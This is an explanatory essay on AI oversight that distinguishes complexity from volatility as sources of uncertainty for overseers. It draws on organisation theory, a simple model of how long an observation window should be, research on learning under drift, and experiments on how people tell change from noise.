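# Complexity and Volatility as Separate Sources of Uncertainty in AI Oversight

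## What are complexity and volatility, and where does the distinction come from?

AI oversight means watching an AI system, judging what it does or will do, and being able to correct or stop it. Overseers are often unsure whether a system is behaving well, and this uncertainty can come from complexity or volatility. Complexity means that many factors affect the outcome, and the effect of each depends on the others. Volatility means that the system or its surroundings change so quickly that what overseers learned a month ago, or even a minute ago, no longer holds. Organisation theorists drew this distinction around 1970 to explain why some managers felt less sure of their decisions than others, and management writers later recommended different remedies for each condition.

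Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a hospital uses a model to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate overnight. Over two years the hospital moves some blood tests from evening to morning, opens a ward for patients leaving intensive care, replaces some of its bedside monitors and changes the form on which nurses record breathing rate. Each change is gradual, and none would do much harm alone. But the new form matters mainly on the wards with the new monitors, and the timing of the blood tests matters mainly for patients on the new ward. The model's errors slowly increase. The staff who review it have plenty of time to investigate, but they cannot explain the increase because they don't understand how the changes interact.

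A trading agent buys and sells a single security, and whether it makes money depends on only a few quantities: the current price, the waiting buy and sell orders, and the agent's own holdings. Its supervisor understands all of them. Then a large seller arrives, and within four seconds the price has moved far from the one on which the agent based its orders. The agent makes several hundred trades before the supervisor has read the alert. A fuller explanation of how the agent chooses its trades would come too late to help.

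### The terms

A little notation keeps the main terms apart. Let y be the outcome that an overseer cares about, such as the hospital model's error rate, and write its value at time t as

y_t = f_t(x_1, …, x_n) + e_t

The x's are the factors that affect the outcome, f_t is the rule that combines them at time t, and e_t is a random disturbance.

Complexity is the number of factors, n, that affect an outcome f(x_1, ..., x_n) and the degree to which each factor's effect depends on the others. If f is a plain sum, an overseer can study twenty factors as twenty separate, small problems. But if raising x_1 helps when x_2 is low and hurts when x_2 is high, studying x_1 alone will mislead the overseer.

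Volatility is how fast the overseen system, or its environment, changes. In the notation, either the x's or the rule f_t changes. The change may come from the world, as in the trading case, or from the AI itself. For example, when a developer replaces a model with a much more capable one, overseers may face a capability jump, a large rise in what AI systems can do between two successive measurements.

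Noise, the e_t in the formula, is random variation in observations that reflects no lasting change. If the hospital model misses three patients on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, its underlying accuracy may not have changed. A short run of noisy results can look just like real change, and telling the two apart is a separate statistical problem.

Coupling is how directly and quickly a disturbance in one part of a system reaches the others. Tight coupling, which leaves little slack, is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Coupling is distinct from complexity, though the two are easily confused. For example, two hospital wards may depend on each other's habits in intricate ways, yet a change in one can take weeks to show up in the other. Trading agents that react to each other's orders can transmit a shock in milliseconds, even if they follow very simple rules.

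Four kinds of oversight tool matter most for the distinction. Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out what happens inside a model. A world model is an explicit model of the environment an AI system acts in, which overseers can use to predict the effects of the system's actions. (AI researchers also use the term for a representation that a system forms internally, which people may be unable to read.) Monitoring is the continuous checking of a running system for signs of trouble. Rollback returns a system, or what it has changed, to an earlier state.

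Interpretability and world models seem to suit complexity because they add understanding. Monitoring and rollback seem to suit volatility because they shorten the time in which a bad change can do damage. Part of that time is the detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm. The two conditions also affect how long the observation window should be, meaning the stretch of past evidence that an overseer uses to judge the present. A long window helps with complexity because it gives more data on how factors interact, but it is a drawback under volatility because it includes more data from before the latest change.

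### From organisation theory to a two-dimensional measure

An early version of the distinction appears in James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). According to Dulz's *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit Power* (1976), Thompson traced uncertainty either to more variables than people can grasp at once or to variables they cannot control or predict. The first source is roughly complexity, while the second includes variables that keep changing, which are a large part of volatility.

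Robert Duncan made this measurable. For *Characteristics of Organizational Environments and Perceived Environmental Uncertainty* (1972), he studied 22 workplace decision-making groups, ten in three manufacturing organisations and twelve in three research and development organisations. He placed each group's environment on two dimensions. The simple-complex dimension was the number of factors the group considered when making decisions and how similar those factors were. The static-dynamic dimension was the degree to which those factors stayed basically the same or kept changing.

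Duncan then used a twelve-item questionnaire scale to measure how uncertain the members felt. According to Dulz, Duncan defined uncertainty as lacking information about the factors relevant to a decision, not knowing how much the organisation would lose if the decision were wrong, and being unable to say confidently how likely those factors are to help or hurt.

Groups in dynamic, complex environments felt the most uncertainty, and groups in static, simple ones felt the least. Groups in dynamic environments felt significantly more uncertain than groups in static ones, whether their environments were simple or complex, so Duncan concluded that change mattered more than complexity.

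There are at least two reasons to be cautious about that ranking. First, all but one of the manufacturing groups had simple environments and all but two of the research groups had complex ones, so comparing simple with complex environments in this sample was almost the same as comparing factories with laboratories. Other differences between them could have hidden or inflated the effect of complexity. Second, Duncan counted the factors that people took into account. A group that overlooked half of the relevant factors would have reported a simple environment and might have felt confident. The hospital's reviewers would be in that position if nobody had thought of the nurses' form. Duncan's measure also left out most of what complexity means in the formula above, because it recorded how many factors there were and how similar they were, but not how they interacted.

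The result did hold up in one further sample, Dulz's survey of twelve manufacturing firms with similar technologies. Dulz questioned the chief executive and the heads of sales, manufacturing and engineering at each firm, 48 people in all. Change again had the strongest association with uncertainty. But executives who saw their environment as dynamic also tended to see it as complex, so the two dimensions were not independent, at least as these executives perceived them. The executives felt highly uncertain about labour, materials and markets regardless of how complex or changeable those areas were. Dulz's explanation was that trouble in those areas reached the firm soonest.

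### What the critics left standing

Researchers soon began to doubt Duncan's measures. H. Kirk Downey, Don Hellriegel and John Slocum tested them in a 1975 article. In *Consensual Uncertainty*, Huff (1978) listed that article among three that had challenged the specific relationships reported by Duncan and by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, who had built another widely used uncertainty scale. Huff still expected both complexity and the stability of relationships to remain important in the study of uncertainty. The vocabulary seems to have survived these challenges, but the claim that change contributes more to uncertainty than complexity does seems to have lost much of its authority.

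In *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Organizational Environment*, Sharfman and Dean (1991) named complexity, instability and the availability of resources as the constructs common to most research on organisational environments. They observed, however, that the field still had no widely accepted set of constructs or measures.

*A Critical Review of the Environmental Uncertainty Literature Since 1987* (McIver, Shimizu and Kim, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lynn Isabella and Sandra Waddock had 225 bank officers play a simulation game. Officers who saw the environment as predictable and open to analysis also saw it as certain, but volatility was not associated with how uncertain they felt. This appears to contradict Duncan. One plausible explanation is that change does not make people uncertain when it follows a known pattern. Road traffic changes greatly between six and eight in the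 morning, but a person who oversees a traffic-control system expects it to. Fast change is a problem for overseers when they cannot foresee it or cannot respond in time.

There is good reason to leave unpredictability out of the definition of volatility, though many writers include it. If volatility means unpredictable change, it produces uncertainty by definition, and we can't learn anything by asking whether it does.

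Complexity and volatility also produce different kinds of ignorance, which Frances Milliken's 1987 account of uncertainty helps to describe. Milliken proposed that managers face three types of uncertainty, which *Defining Uncertainty* (Gibbons and Chung, 1995) sets out and extends. State uncertainty is being unable to say how likely future events are. Effect uncertainty is not understanding what an event will do to one's own organisation. Response uncertainty is not knowing what one's options are, or what will follow from choosing one. The trading supervisor faces mainly state uncertainty, because nobody can say where the price will be in ten seconds, though the consequences of any given price are clear. The hospital's reviewers face mainly effect uncertainty, because they could list every change in practice for the past two years and still not know how those changes affected the model. Milliken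 did not connect these types to complexity and volatility, and the match is only approximate, but it explains why information that reduces one kind of uncertainty may not reduce the other.

### Different conditions, different remedies

Duncan wanted to explain uncertainty, but the argument that complexity and volatility call for different responses became prominent through the acronym "VUCA", which stands for volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity. According to *Clarifying the conceptual map of VUCA* (Taskan, Junça-Silva and Caetano, 2022), the US Army War College coined the term in the late 1990s to describe the world after the Cold War. Businesses adopted it, especially after the 2008 financial crisis, and it became a general word for turbulent times.

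Bennett and Lemoine (2014), in *What a difference a word makes*, objected to this lumping together. If leaders treat the four conditions as one, they argued, they cannot direct scarce resources to the problem they actually have. For volatility their answer is agility, which in practice means paying for slack: a firm might stockpile inventory, or hire more people than it needs today, so that it can absorb a disruption. For complexity their answer is restructuring. A firm should reorganise to match the complexity outside it, hire or train specialists, and build up enough resources to deal with all the parts. (They prescribe gathering information for uncertainty, and experiments for ambiguity.)

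The remedies could go to waste if a firm swapped them. If a company trades in thirty countries, each with its own tariffs and regulations, a full warehouse will not help it understand how those rules interact. A company whose only supplier has just flooded needs parts, not another tariff specialist. Both companies would say they faced a VUCA world, even though they need different remedies.

*Leading through volatility and uncertainty* (Lemoine, 2020) later applied the scheme to the coronavirus pandemic. Lemoine wrote that most business climates show only one or two of the four attributes. In his account, the pandemic began as an ambiguous situation and then settled into volatility and high uncertainty, for which he advised investing in information and using it to build agility and contingency options. So the diagnosis can change during a crisis, and the right response changes with it.

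The evidence for this framework is rather thin. Taskan and colleagues began with 833 papers, of which 26 met their criteria, and found so few empirical studies that they could not assess how using the framework had affected businesses. Bennett and Lemoine's prescriptions are therefore reasoned advice, without a body of trials to support them. Taskan and colleagues also found that writers define the terms through one another. In the definitions of volatility they collected, "change" was the most common theme, with 33 mentions, but "uncertainty" and "unpredictability" came next, with 11 each.

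Organisation theory offers some independent support for matching the response to the condition. In *Structure in fives*, Mintzberg (1980) associated simple, stable environments with organisations that centralise power. Complex but stable environments typically go with professional bureaucracies, such as hospitals and universities, where highly trained specialists hold much of the power and standardised skills keep their work coordinated. Both environments are stable, so complexity alone seems to be enough to change how an organisation should work. Mintzberg's response to complexity, like Bennett and Lemoine's, is to rely on people who understand the parts.

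Huff pointed out that theorists advised decision-makers to learn the rules by trial and error in fairly certain conditions, and to stay flexible and not look for rules in unpredictable ones. They had much less advice for people who could not tell which conditions they were in, because some observers reported stable rules and others denied that there were any. She called this disagreement "consensual uncertainty" and suggested acting on several interpretations at once. An oversight team could easily face the same problem, with one engineer convinced that a model's errors follow a pattern and another convinced that the pattern changes every week.

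### The grid, with AI in it

Crossing Duncan's dimensions gives four cells. *Scanning behavior and strategic uncertainty* (2004) attributes some of the mixed results in research on how managers scan their surroundings to measures that ignored the interaction between complexity and variability. It proposes sorting uncertainty into four categories instead. The grid below places one AI system in each cell.

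| | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| **Few factors, mostly independent** | A model that reads printed postcodes on letters | An agent that trades a single security |
| **Many factors that interact** | A model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate | Several hundred coding agents that edit the same live software |

The postcode reader needs little more than an occasional accuracy check. The trading agent and the hospital model are the two cases from the beginning. Each coding agent's edits can alter what the other agents' edits do, and the software may have changed again before anyone finishes tracing the last fault.

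Both dimensions are scales, and where to draw the lines is a matter of judgement. Whether a change counts as fast depends on the overseer. A change that takes a day is slow for an automatic monitor that checks every second but fast for a committee that meets once a quarter. The same AI system can therefore sit in the left-hand column for one overseer and the right-hand column for another, and an organisation can move it between columns by speeding up its reviews, without changing the system.

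The grid of complexity and volatility comes from the study of managers. No standard text in AI safety sets out the two together, so anyone who applies the grid to AI oversight has to argue that it fits, and that argument could fail at several steps.

The first is from feelings to errors. Duncan and Dulz measured how uncertain people felt, but designers of AI oversight need to know when overseers will be wrong. A confident reviewer who has missed a factor is more dangerous than a worried one who has not. Which condition feels more uncertain is therefore only weak evidence of which one causes more mistakes.

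Organisation theorists locate complexity mostly outside the firm, in customers, suppliers and regulators. With an AI system, complexity can also lie inside, because even the system's developers only partly understand its internal workings. The overseers of the hospital model may struggle to understand the hospital, the model, or both. This is why the pairing includes two tools for complexity, interpretability for the inside of the system and a world model for its surroundings. Organisation theory gives no guidance on how to divide effort between them.

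The remedies also apply only partly to AI oversight. Interpretability resembles Bennett and Lemoine's specialists because both provide understanding of the parts. Rollback resembles their slack only loosely. Spare stock lets a firm keep operating through a disruption, whereas rollback tries to undo one, which is not always possible. A completed trade, for example, can be impossible to undo because what was traded usually belongs to someone else by then.

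The biggest difficulty is that complexity can produce volatility. In 1965, Fred Emery and Eric Trist described environments they called turbulent fields. Dulz explains that change in these environments comes from the field itself as well as from the dealings of the organisations within it. Their example was a company that canned vegetables. It did not recognise that it was in such a field, and it was unprepared when the market for its product shrank. Faster monitoring would have detected the fall in sales sooner, but to predict the fall, the company would have had to understand the interactions that led to it.

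## Why does complexity call for a longer record and volatility for a shorter one?

An overseer must choose how long an observation window to use, whether or not complexity has produced the volatility. Complexity favours a long window, while volatility favours a short one. A small invented model shows the best compromise.

### A model of the observation window

Suppose an overseer predicts a risk score for each case that an AI system handles, and the score depends on d factors. (In the earlier formula n was the number of factors; from here on it is the number of observations.) The overseer allows for a separate effect of each factor and a joint effect of each pair. With a baseline added, the number of quantities to estimate is

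p = 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2

Four factors give 11 unknowns and twenty factors give 211, so five times as many factors mean about nineteen times as many unknowns.

Each observation consists of the factors' values and a score that includes noise with variance s. Between observations, the true effects move by small random steps, as likely up as down. V, which represents volatility, is the total variance of those steps across all p effects. The overseer estimates the effects from the last n observations by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the total squared gap between predicted and observed scores. The error is the average squared difference between the next prediction and the score that the current effects would produce without noise. It has two parts.

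The first part comes from noise. If the factors are independent and the overseer has scaled each to have mean zero and variance one, the products of pairs also have mean zero and variance one, and no two of these inputs are correlated. With n well above p, the overseer can then in effect estimate each unknown separately, as an average of n noisy readings, which has variance s/n. A prediction uses all p estimates, so their errors add up to sp/n.

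The second part comes from drift. The fitted effects are roughly the average effects over the window, but the overseer needs the current ones. A step that happened just after the oldest observation is missing from only one observation in n, so the average includes nearly all of it. A step that happened just before the newest observation is missing from almost all of them, so the average includes hardly any of it. In general, a step that is missing from a fraction u of the observations adds u²V to the error. Over the window, u runs evenly from 0 to 1, and the average of u² over that range is 1/3. The n steps therefore add about Vn/3, and the whole error is

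error ≈ sp/n + Vn/3

A longer window reduces the first part and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −sp/n² + V/3, is zero, which gives the best window n* and the error at that window:

n* = √(3sp/V)

smallest error = 2√(spV/3)

Quadrupling p doubles the length of the best window, because there are more unknowns to estimate from the same evidence, while quadrupling V halves it, because old observations go out of date sooner. Either change doubles the error. The error depends on the product of p and V, so volatility adds more error in a complex system than in a simple one.

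Noise also lengthens the best window, which is one reason to distinguish it from volatility. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) describes the same opposition for a Kalman filter, a method that revises its estimate after every observation. The filter's ideal weight on a new observation rises with volatility and falls with noise.

### Four cases

With s = 1, an error of 1 is as large as the noise in a single observation.

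| Factors | Unknowns (p) | Drift per observation (V) | Best window (n*) | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 0.0001 | 574 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 211 | 0.0001 | 2,516 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 211 | 0.01 | 252, by the formula | No usable estimate |

The second row resembles the trading agent, and the third resembles the hospital model. If the hospital's reviewers could check ten patients a day, they would need more than eight months to collect 2,516 observations. They could not use the trading supervisor's window, because 57 observations cannot determine 211 unknowns. If the trading supervisor used the hospital's window, the noise part of the error would almost vanish, but the drift part would be about 8.4, more than twenty times the smallest error the supervisor could achieve.

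In the last row the formula gives a window of 252 observations for 211 unknowns and an error of about 1.7. That error is far too low, because sp/n is accurate only when n is well above p. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) proved that if the true effects could be anything, no method can guarantee an estimation error below sp/(n − p + 1), however the inputs are distributed. Here that bound is 211/42, or about 5. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that when the inputs follow a bell curve, the exact error of least squares is slightly higher, at sp/(n − p − 1). Roughly doubling the window would reduce the estimation error, but drift would then keep the total error above 2. With any window, the typical error in the prediction would be larger than the noise in a single observation.

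The approximation also understates the noise part a little in the second row, because 57 observations are only about five times the 11 unknowns. The bell-curve formula gives 0.24 instead of 0.19.

### Earlier results on learning under drift

Computer scientists who study learning derived a very similar formula in a different way. David Helmbold and Philip Long began this work in the early 1990s, and *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reviews it. The learner sorts items into two classes, and the correct rule changes a little at every step. Drift is the share of items whose correct class changes in one step. Complexity is the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the size of the largest group of items that the rules can label in every possible way.

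In the best general result that Hanneke and colleagues report, Long showed that a learner can keep its error rate below ε as long as drift is no more than about ε² divided by the complexity. The achievable error rate is therefore about the square root of the product of complexity and drift, as in the model above. To halve its error rate, a learner needs drift to be four times slower. Helmbold and Long proved that for some common kinds of rule, such as dividing items with a straight line or a plane, no method can tolerate drift more than a constant factor faster than Long's limit.

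Those results assume that some rule in the set always labels items correctly. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, treat a harder setting in which even the best rule makes mistakes. As in the small model, the best window grows with complexity and shrinks with drift, but the exponents differ. The window is proportional to the cube root of complexity and inversely proportional to drift raised to the power 2/3, so eight times the complexity doubles it and eight times the drift cuts it to a quarter. The error grows as the cube root of the product of complexity and drift, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

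All of these results assume a limit on how much the rule as a whole changes, and the small model does the same by fixing V. If instead every effect drifts at its own rate v, so that V = pv, then p cancels out of the formula for the best window, which becomes √(3s/v), and the error becomes 2p√(sv/3). Complexity no longer lengthens the best window, though it still sets a minimum, since n has to exceed p. The error also grows faster with complexity than it does when V is fixed, in direct proportion to p. So complexity calls for a longer record when extra factors bring little extra drift, but the case for a longer record weakens when every new factor is as unstable as the old ones.

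### When change or complexity takes another form

The model assumes that steps are as likely to reverse as to continue, so they partly cancel out. If every step goes in the same direction, the average over the window lags n/2 steps behind the present, and the drift part of the error becomes Vn²/4. The best window is then the cube root of 2sp/V. With four factors and slow drift, the best window falls from 574 observations to about 60, even though the steps are no larger. Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, derives a similar cube-root law for a method that gradually discounts old data.

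The economists Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) proved a version of the same result in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*. For regressions whose effects change smoothly over a record of T observations, they showed that the best window grows in proportion to T to the power 2/3. This agrees with the cube-root law, because spreading the same change over a record twice as long halves each step and so quarters V.

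Change can also come in sudden breaks, for example when a developer replaces a model. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyse a system that stays constant between such breaks. If the overseer uses only observations made since the last break, there is no drift error, and for a linear model the remaining error is roughly proportional to p divided by the number of those observations. In their simulation of a break, the best window length was close to the time since the break. Older data can still help when the break was small, because the harm grows with the square of the older data's share of the window.

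Complexity determines how long the overseer must wait after each break before estimating the effects again. With four factors, a dozen observations are barely enough to fit the effects, and a few dozen give a fair estimate. With twenty factors, fitting the effects takes at least 211 observations. If breaks came every 200 observations, the overseer could never do this using only data collected since the last break.

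The count of 211 allows for the possibility that every pair of factors matters. If only a few do, the overseer needs less evidence, even without knowing which ones. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) analyses systems that send each request to one of several language models. The amount of data these systems need depends on the number of factors that matter multiplied by a logarithm of the total number. If 10 of the 211 effects matter, the size of the overseer's problem is 10 × log 211, or about 54, ignoring constants.

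Research on language models gives some reason to expect that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions between parts of the input were enough to reproduce a model's output closely. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same concentration in models from several developers. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that when many parts of an input interact, smaller groups of the same parts usually interact as well. A search that uses this pattern needs only a tenth as many runs of the model as an earlier method. But these findings are weak evidence about how wards, forms and monitors interact in a hospital, because they concern interactions within a piece of text.

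Prior knowledge can also lower the effective number of unknowns. In Singh's method, each estimate is a weighted average of a prior guess and the value fitted to recent data. The weight on the guess is ρ/(μ + ρ), where ρ is the strength of the prior and μ measures how much the relevant input has varied recently. When an input has hardly varied, the estimate stays close to the guess, so the overseer doesn't have to learn that input's effect from scratch. But a wrong guess about such an input will persist, because there is little data to correct it.

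### Evidence from real records

The closest published match to the pairing of complexity and volatility comes from finance. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides prediction error into three parts. Two correspond to the noise and drift parts above. The third is misspecification, the error that remains because a simple model cannot represent the true pattern, however much data it gets. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, the true pattern is a straight line plus a small wave, and the slope of the line drifts by η each period. Ignoring constants, the best window is η^(−1/2) periods for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible one that can represent the wave. For η = 0.0001, these windows are 100 and about 250 periods. The flexible model is the better choice only if drift is slow enough for it to use its longer window.

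Capponi and colleagues then predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months did better in more than half of the industries than a random forest, a much more flexible model, fitted to the whole record. Because both the model and the window differ, this comparison can't show which of them mattered. A cleaner comparison is between random forests fitted to each window. The forest fitted to the shorter window did better in at least half of the industries in several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003.

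Their own method, which chooses the model and the window together, predicted 4.9 per cent of the variation in returns, about a seventh more than the best fixed window. Its advantage was large in the 1990 recession, when the longer windows did worse than a forecast of zero. But a shorter window was not always much better in turbulent periods. In the 2001 recession, the best long window predicted 11.7 per cent of the variation, close to the new method's 12.5 per cent.

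Hospital records can go out of date much more slowly. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a model separately on each year of data from Hong Kong's public hospitals from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the version trained on 2008 data gave the higher risk to the patient who died 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the version trained on 2017 data. Since the ten-year-old data were only slightly worse, pooling several years would probably be better than using the latest year alone. However, this measure covers only how the model ranks patients, and a model can rank patients well while overstating everyone's risk.

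### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for n* is hard to apply directly because overseers rarely know V. Mazzetto and Upfal's method doesn't require it. The method starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the results from the latest r observations with those from the latest 2r, and it stops when the two differ by more than noise could plausibly explain. Its error is at most a constant factor larger than the theory guarantees for someone who knows the drift in advance.

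An overseer can also avoid relying on one window. *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series* found that averaging predictions from several windows generally beat using a single window in simulations, though by less on real data. More elaborate ways of combining the windows gave almost no further improvement. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes weights that can range from treating all data equally to using only the newest.

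These methods find a good window for a given p and V, but they cannot reduce the error much below the level that p and V set. To reduce it further, the overseer has to change p or V, for example by observing more often. V measures drift per observation, so an overseer who collects ten times as many independent observations a day faces a tenth as much drift from one to the next. This isn't always possible. Capponi and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on companies' quarterly accounts cannot easily get them more often.

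An overseer can also reduce p by understanding the system better, or reduce V by slowing the change itself. Halving either one cuts the error by about 30 per cent. The overseer with twenty factors and fast drift had no usable estimate. If this overseer learns which 11 of the 211 effects matter, the error falls to 0.38 with a window of 57 observations. If the system instead changes a hundred times more slowly, the error falls to 0.17, but the overseer needs 2,516 observations.

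## How can an overseer tell which of the two is causing its errors?

An overseer who has time either to understand a system better or to slow it down, but not both, needs to know whether complexity or volatility is causing the errors. The error rate alone doesn't show this. If the hospital's model missed more patients this month than last, the hospital may have changed, the reviewers may never have understood how its wards and forms interact, or the month may just have been unlucky.

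Most of the relevant research is about how people and machines distinguish change from noise. That problem is simpler than the overseer's because it can arise with a single quantity and no interactions.

### How far to move after a surprise

Suppose the overseer tracks a model's average score on a fixed set of tasks. Between observations the true score takes a small random step with variance v, and each observation adds noise with variance s. The overseer has an estimate m, and w is the variance of its error. When a new observation o arrives, the Kalman filter gives a rule for how far to move the estimate:

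new estimate = m + K(o − m), where K = (w + v)/(w + v + s)

The gain K is how far the overseer moves its estimate toward the observation, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (believing it completely). The numerator, w + v, is the uncertainty about the true score just before the observation arrives, including uncertainty from the latest step. The denominator adds the noise. After the observation, the remaining uncertainty is (1 − K)(w + v), which becomes w in the next round.

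If v and s stay constant, K settles at a steady value. If P stands for w + v, then at the steady state P² = vP + vs, so P = (v + √(v² + 4vs))/2 and K = P/(P + s). In the table, the typical surprise is the standard deviation of the gap between an observation and the estimate, √(P + s).

| Drift variance (v) | Noise variance (s) | Steady gain (K) | Typical surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
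| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 10.5 |

With a gain of 0.62, the latest two observations carry about 85 per cent of the weight in the estimate. With a gain of 0.10, the latest seven carry about half, so a low gain works like a long observation window. The top and bottom rows have the same gain because the gain depends only on the ratio of v to s. But surprises are ten times larger in the bottom row, so an overseer who reacted to their size would move the estimate most in a case that calls for moving it little.

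### Telling change from noise

The rule assumes that the overseer knows v and s, but overseers rarely do. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) studies a learner who has to estimate both from the outcomes. Volatility and noise both widen the spread of outcomes, but they affect the correlation between neighbouring outcomes differently. Volatility increases it, because a change in the true value carries over to every later observation. Noise reduces it, because the noise in each observation is independent of the rest.

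An overseer can test for drift by checking whether observations further apart differ more. If drift adds variance v at each step and noise adds variance s to each observation, the difference between two observations k steps apart has variance kv + 2s. If there is only noise, this variance is the same at every gap. With v = 0.01 and s = 1, it is 2.01 for neighbouring observations, 3 at a gap of 100 steps and 6 at a gap of 400. The extra 0.01 between neighbours is too small to detect reliably, so slow drift becomes visible only in a long record.

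Piray and Daw built a model that estimates volatility and noise together, then disabled each part in turn. Without the part that estimates noise, the model treated noise as change and raised its gain when noise increased. Without the part that estimates volatility, it treated change as noise and lowered its gain when the true value began to move faster. Both adjustments went in the wrong direction, which is worse than making no adjustment. An oversight team that didn't account for noise would revise its view of a model after every bad week, and would revise it most when weekly results were least reliable. A team that didn't account for volatility would attribute a real decline to chance.

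The model also explains an old finding about conditioned animals. When food no longer follows a light, animals that always received food after the light stop responding to it sooner than animals that received food half the time, because a missing meal is ordinary noise for the second group.

### How well people do it

People can make both adjustments, at least when they know that both sources exist. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,532 people played an online game, using a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird as it moved along a line. The bird's movement supplied the volatility and the wind supplied the noise. Each player faced all four combinations of low or high volatility and low or high noise. The researchers measured how far players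 moved the bucket as a fraction of their last miss, which is the human counterpart of K. On average, this fraction was larger when volatility was high (t = 10.72) and smaller when noise was high (t = −22.06). Chance alone would rarely produce a t value above 2 or below −2.

Many players did the opposite of the average. Using strict thresholds from an earlier sample, Fang and Piray found 526 players who responded clearly and correctly to both sources. Another 349 behaved like the noise-blind model and 315 like the volatility-blind one, while the remaining 1,342 fitted none of these patterns. Some of the reversals may be measurement error, since each player had only one block of trials in each condition. Even so, among the players with a clear pattern, more confused the two sources (664) than told them apart (526).

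Many oversight records contain only passes and failures. As Piray and Daw point out, the spread of yes-or-no outcomes depends only on their average, so it can't serve as a separate measure of noise. The order of the outcomes still helps. In two further games with yes-or-no outcomes, 723 of Fang and Piray's players again learned faster under volatility and more slowly under noise.

Smaller experiments are less encouraging. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, asked 70 people to choose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied. Volatile blocks with little noise covered about the same range of outcomes as stable blocks with a lot of noise, so participants could tell them apart only by the pattern over time. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but they did not consistently adjust for noise. In the stable blocks,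 they learned faster when there was more noise, when they should have learned more slowly. An ideal learner behaved much the same way once the researchers made its estimates of volatility and noise coarse, which suggests that people try to allow for noise but often mistake it for change. In two experiments with 80 and 160 people, McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, found that volatility raised learning rates only when noise was low.

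One likely reason for the difference is that players of the bird game learned about the bird and the wind from its story. Nobody tells an overseer that a model's week of poor performance has two possible causes, so overseers are probably more like Pulcu and Browning's participants.

### When another look is worth the cost

Volatility and noise also have opposite effects on the value of gathering more evidence. Piray analysed an agent that chooses repeatedly between options and can learn about an option only by trying it. The value of trying one is its expected reward plus a bonus for the information gained. Piray proved that this bonus increases or stays the same as volatility rises, and decreases or stays the same as noise rises.

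Clean readings are worth at least as much as noisy ones, because a person with clean readings could always add random errors to them and then do whatever a person with noisy readings would do. Volatility, by contrast, can make the next observation more valuable. It keeps making old knowledge out of date, so the observation can shift the estimate further, and the agent can pursue the option if the news is good and drop it if the news is bad.

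Treating all uncertainty alike can therefore reduce reward. In one of Piray's simulations, four options differed mainly in how noisy they were. Two standard strategies that favour uncertain options lost about 105 and 100 units of reward relative to the best choices, while a strategy that never explored lost only 85. In a separate test, an agent that did not account for noise tried the noisy options 2.6 times as often as one that estimated both sources of uncertainty. The proof covers only bell-curve noise and values that drift in random steps.

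All these results concern noise, not complexity, and none comes from people overseeing AI, so applying them to overseers is an inference. If the inference holds, a team with a limited audit budget should spend more of it on systems that are changing and less on systems whose scores are only noisy.

### When an unmeasured factor looks like change

Complexity adds a difficulty that the bird game doesn't have. Suppose the risk to a patient is x times z, where x is a symptom score that the hospital records and z is a slowly changing condition that it doesn't record, such as how long patients wait for a doctor. While z is 1, each unit of x adds one unit of risk. Over a year z rises to 2, and each unit of x then adds two. The reviewers, who see only x and the outcome, find that the effect of x has doubled. If they measure z and use xz as the input, its estimated effect stays at 1 all year, and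 the rule no longer appears to change.

Patients now wait longer, but the rule connecting symptoms, waiting and risk has stayed the same. Suppose x has mean zero and variance one, the noise variance is 1, and the reviewers have 100 observations from each half of the year, with z at 1 in the first half and 2 in the second. If they pool all the data and ignore z, they estimate an effect of about 1.5, and their current predictions have an average squared error of about 0.25. Using only the latest 100 observations cuts this error to 0.010, and measuring z cuts it to 0.008, which is only slightly better. Measuring z helps much more when waiting times fall and z returns to 1. Reviewers who relied on the recent data then have an error of about 1, compared with 0.002 for those who measure z.

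Computer scientists call a change in the statistical pattern that a model has learned "concept drift". The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) lists changes in unmeasurable hidden variables among the possible causes of drift. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, by Widmer and Kubat, describes an early example, a program that learned when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass work to others. The program measured only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. What a given queue length meant depended on the unmeasured mix of jobs, so the right rule seemed to change whenever the mix did.

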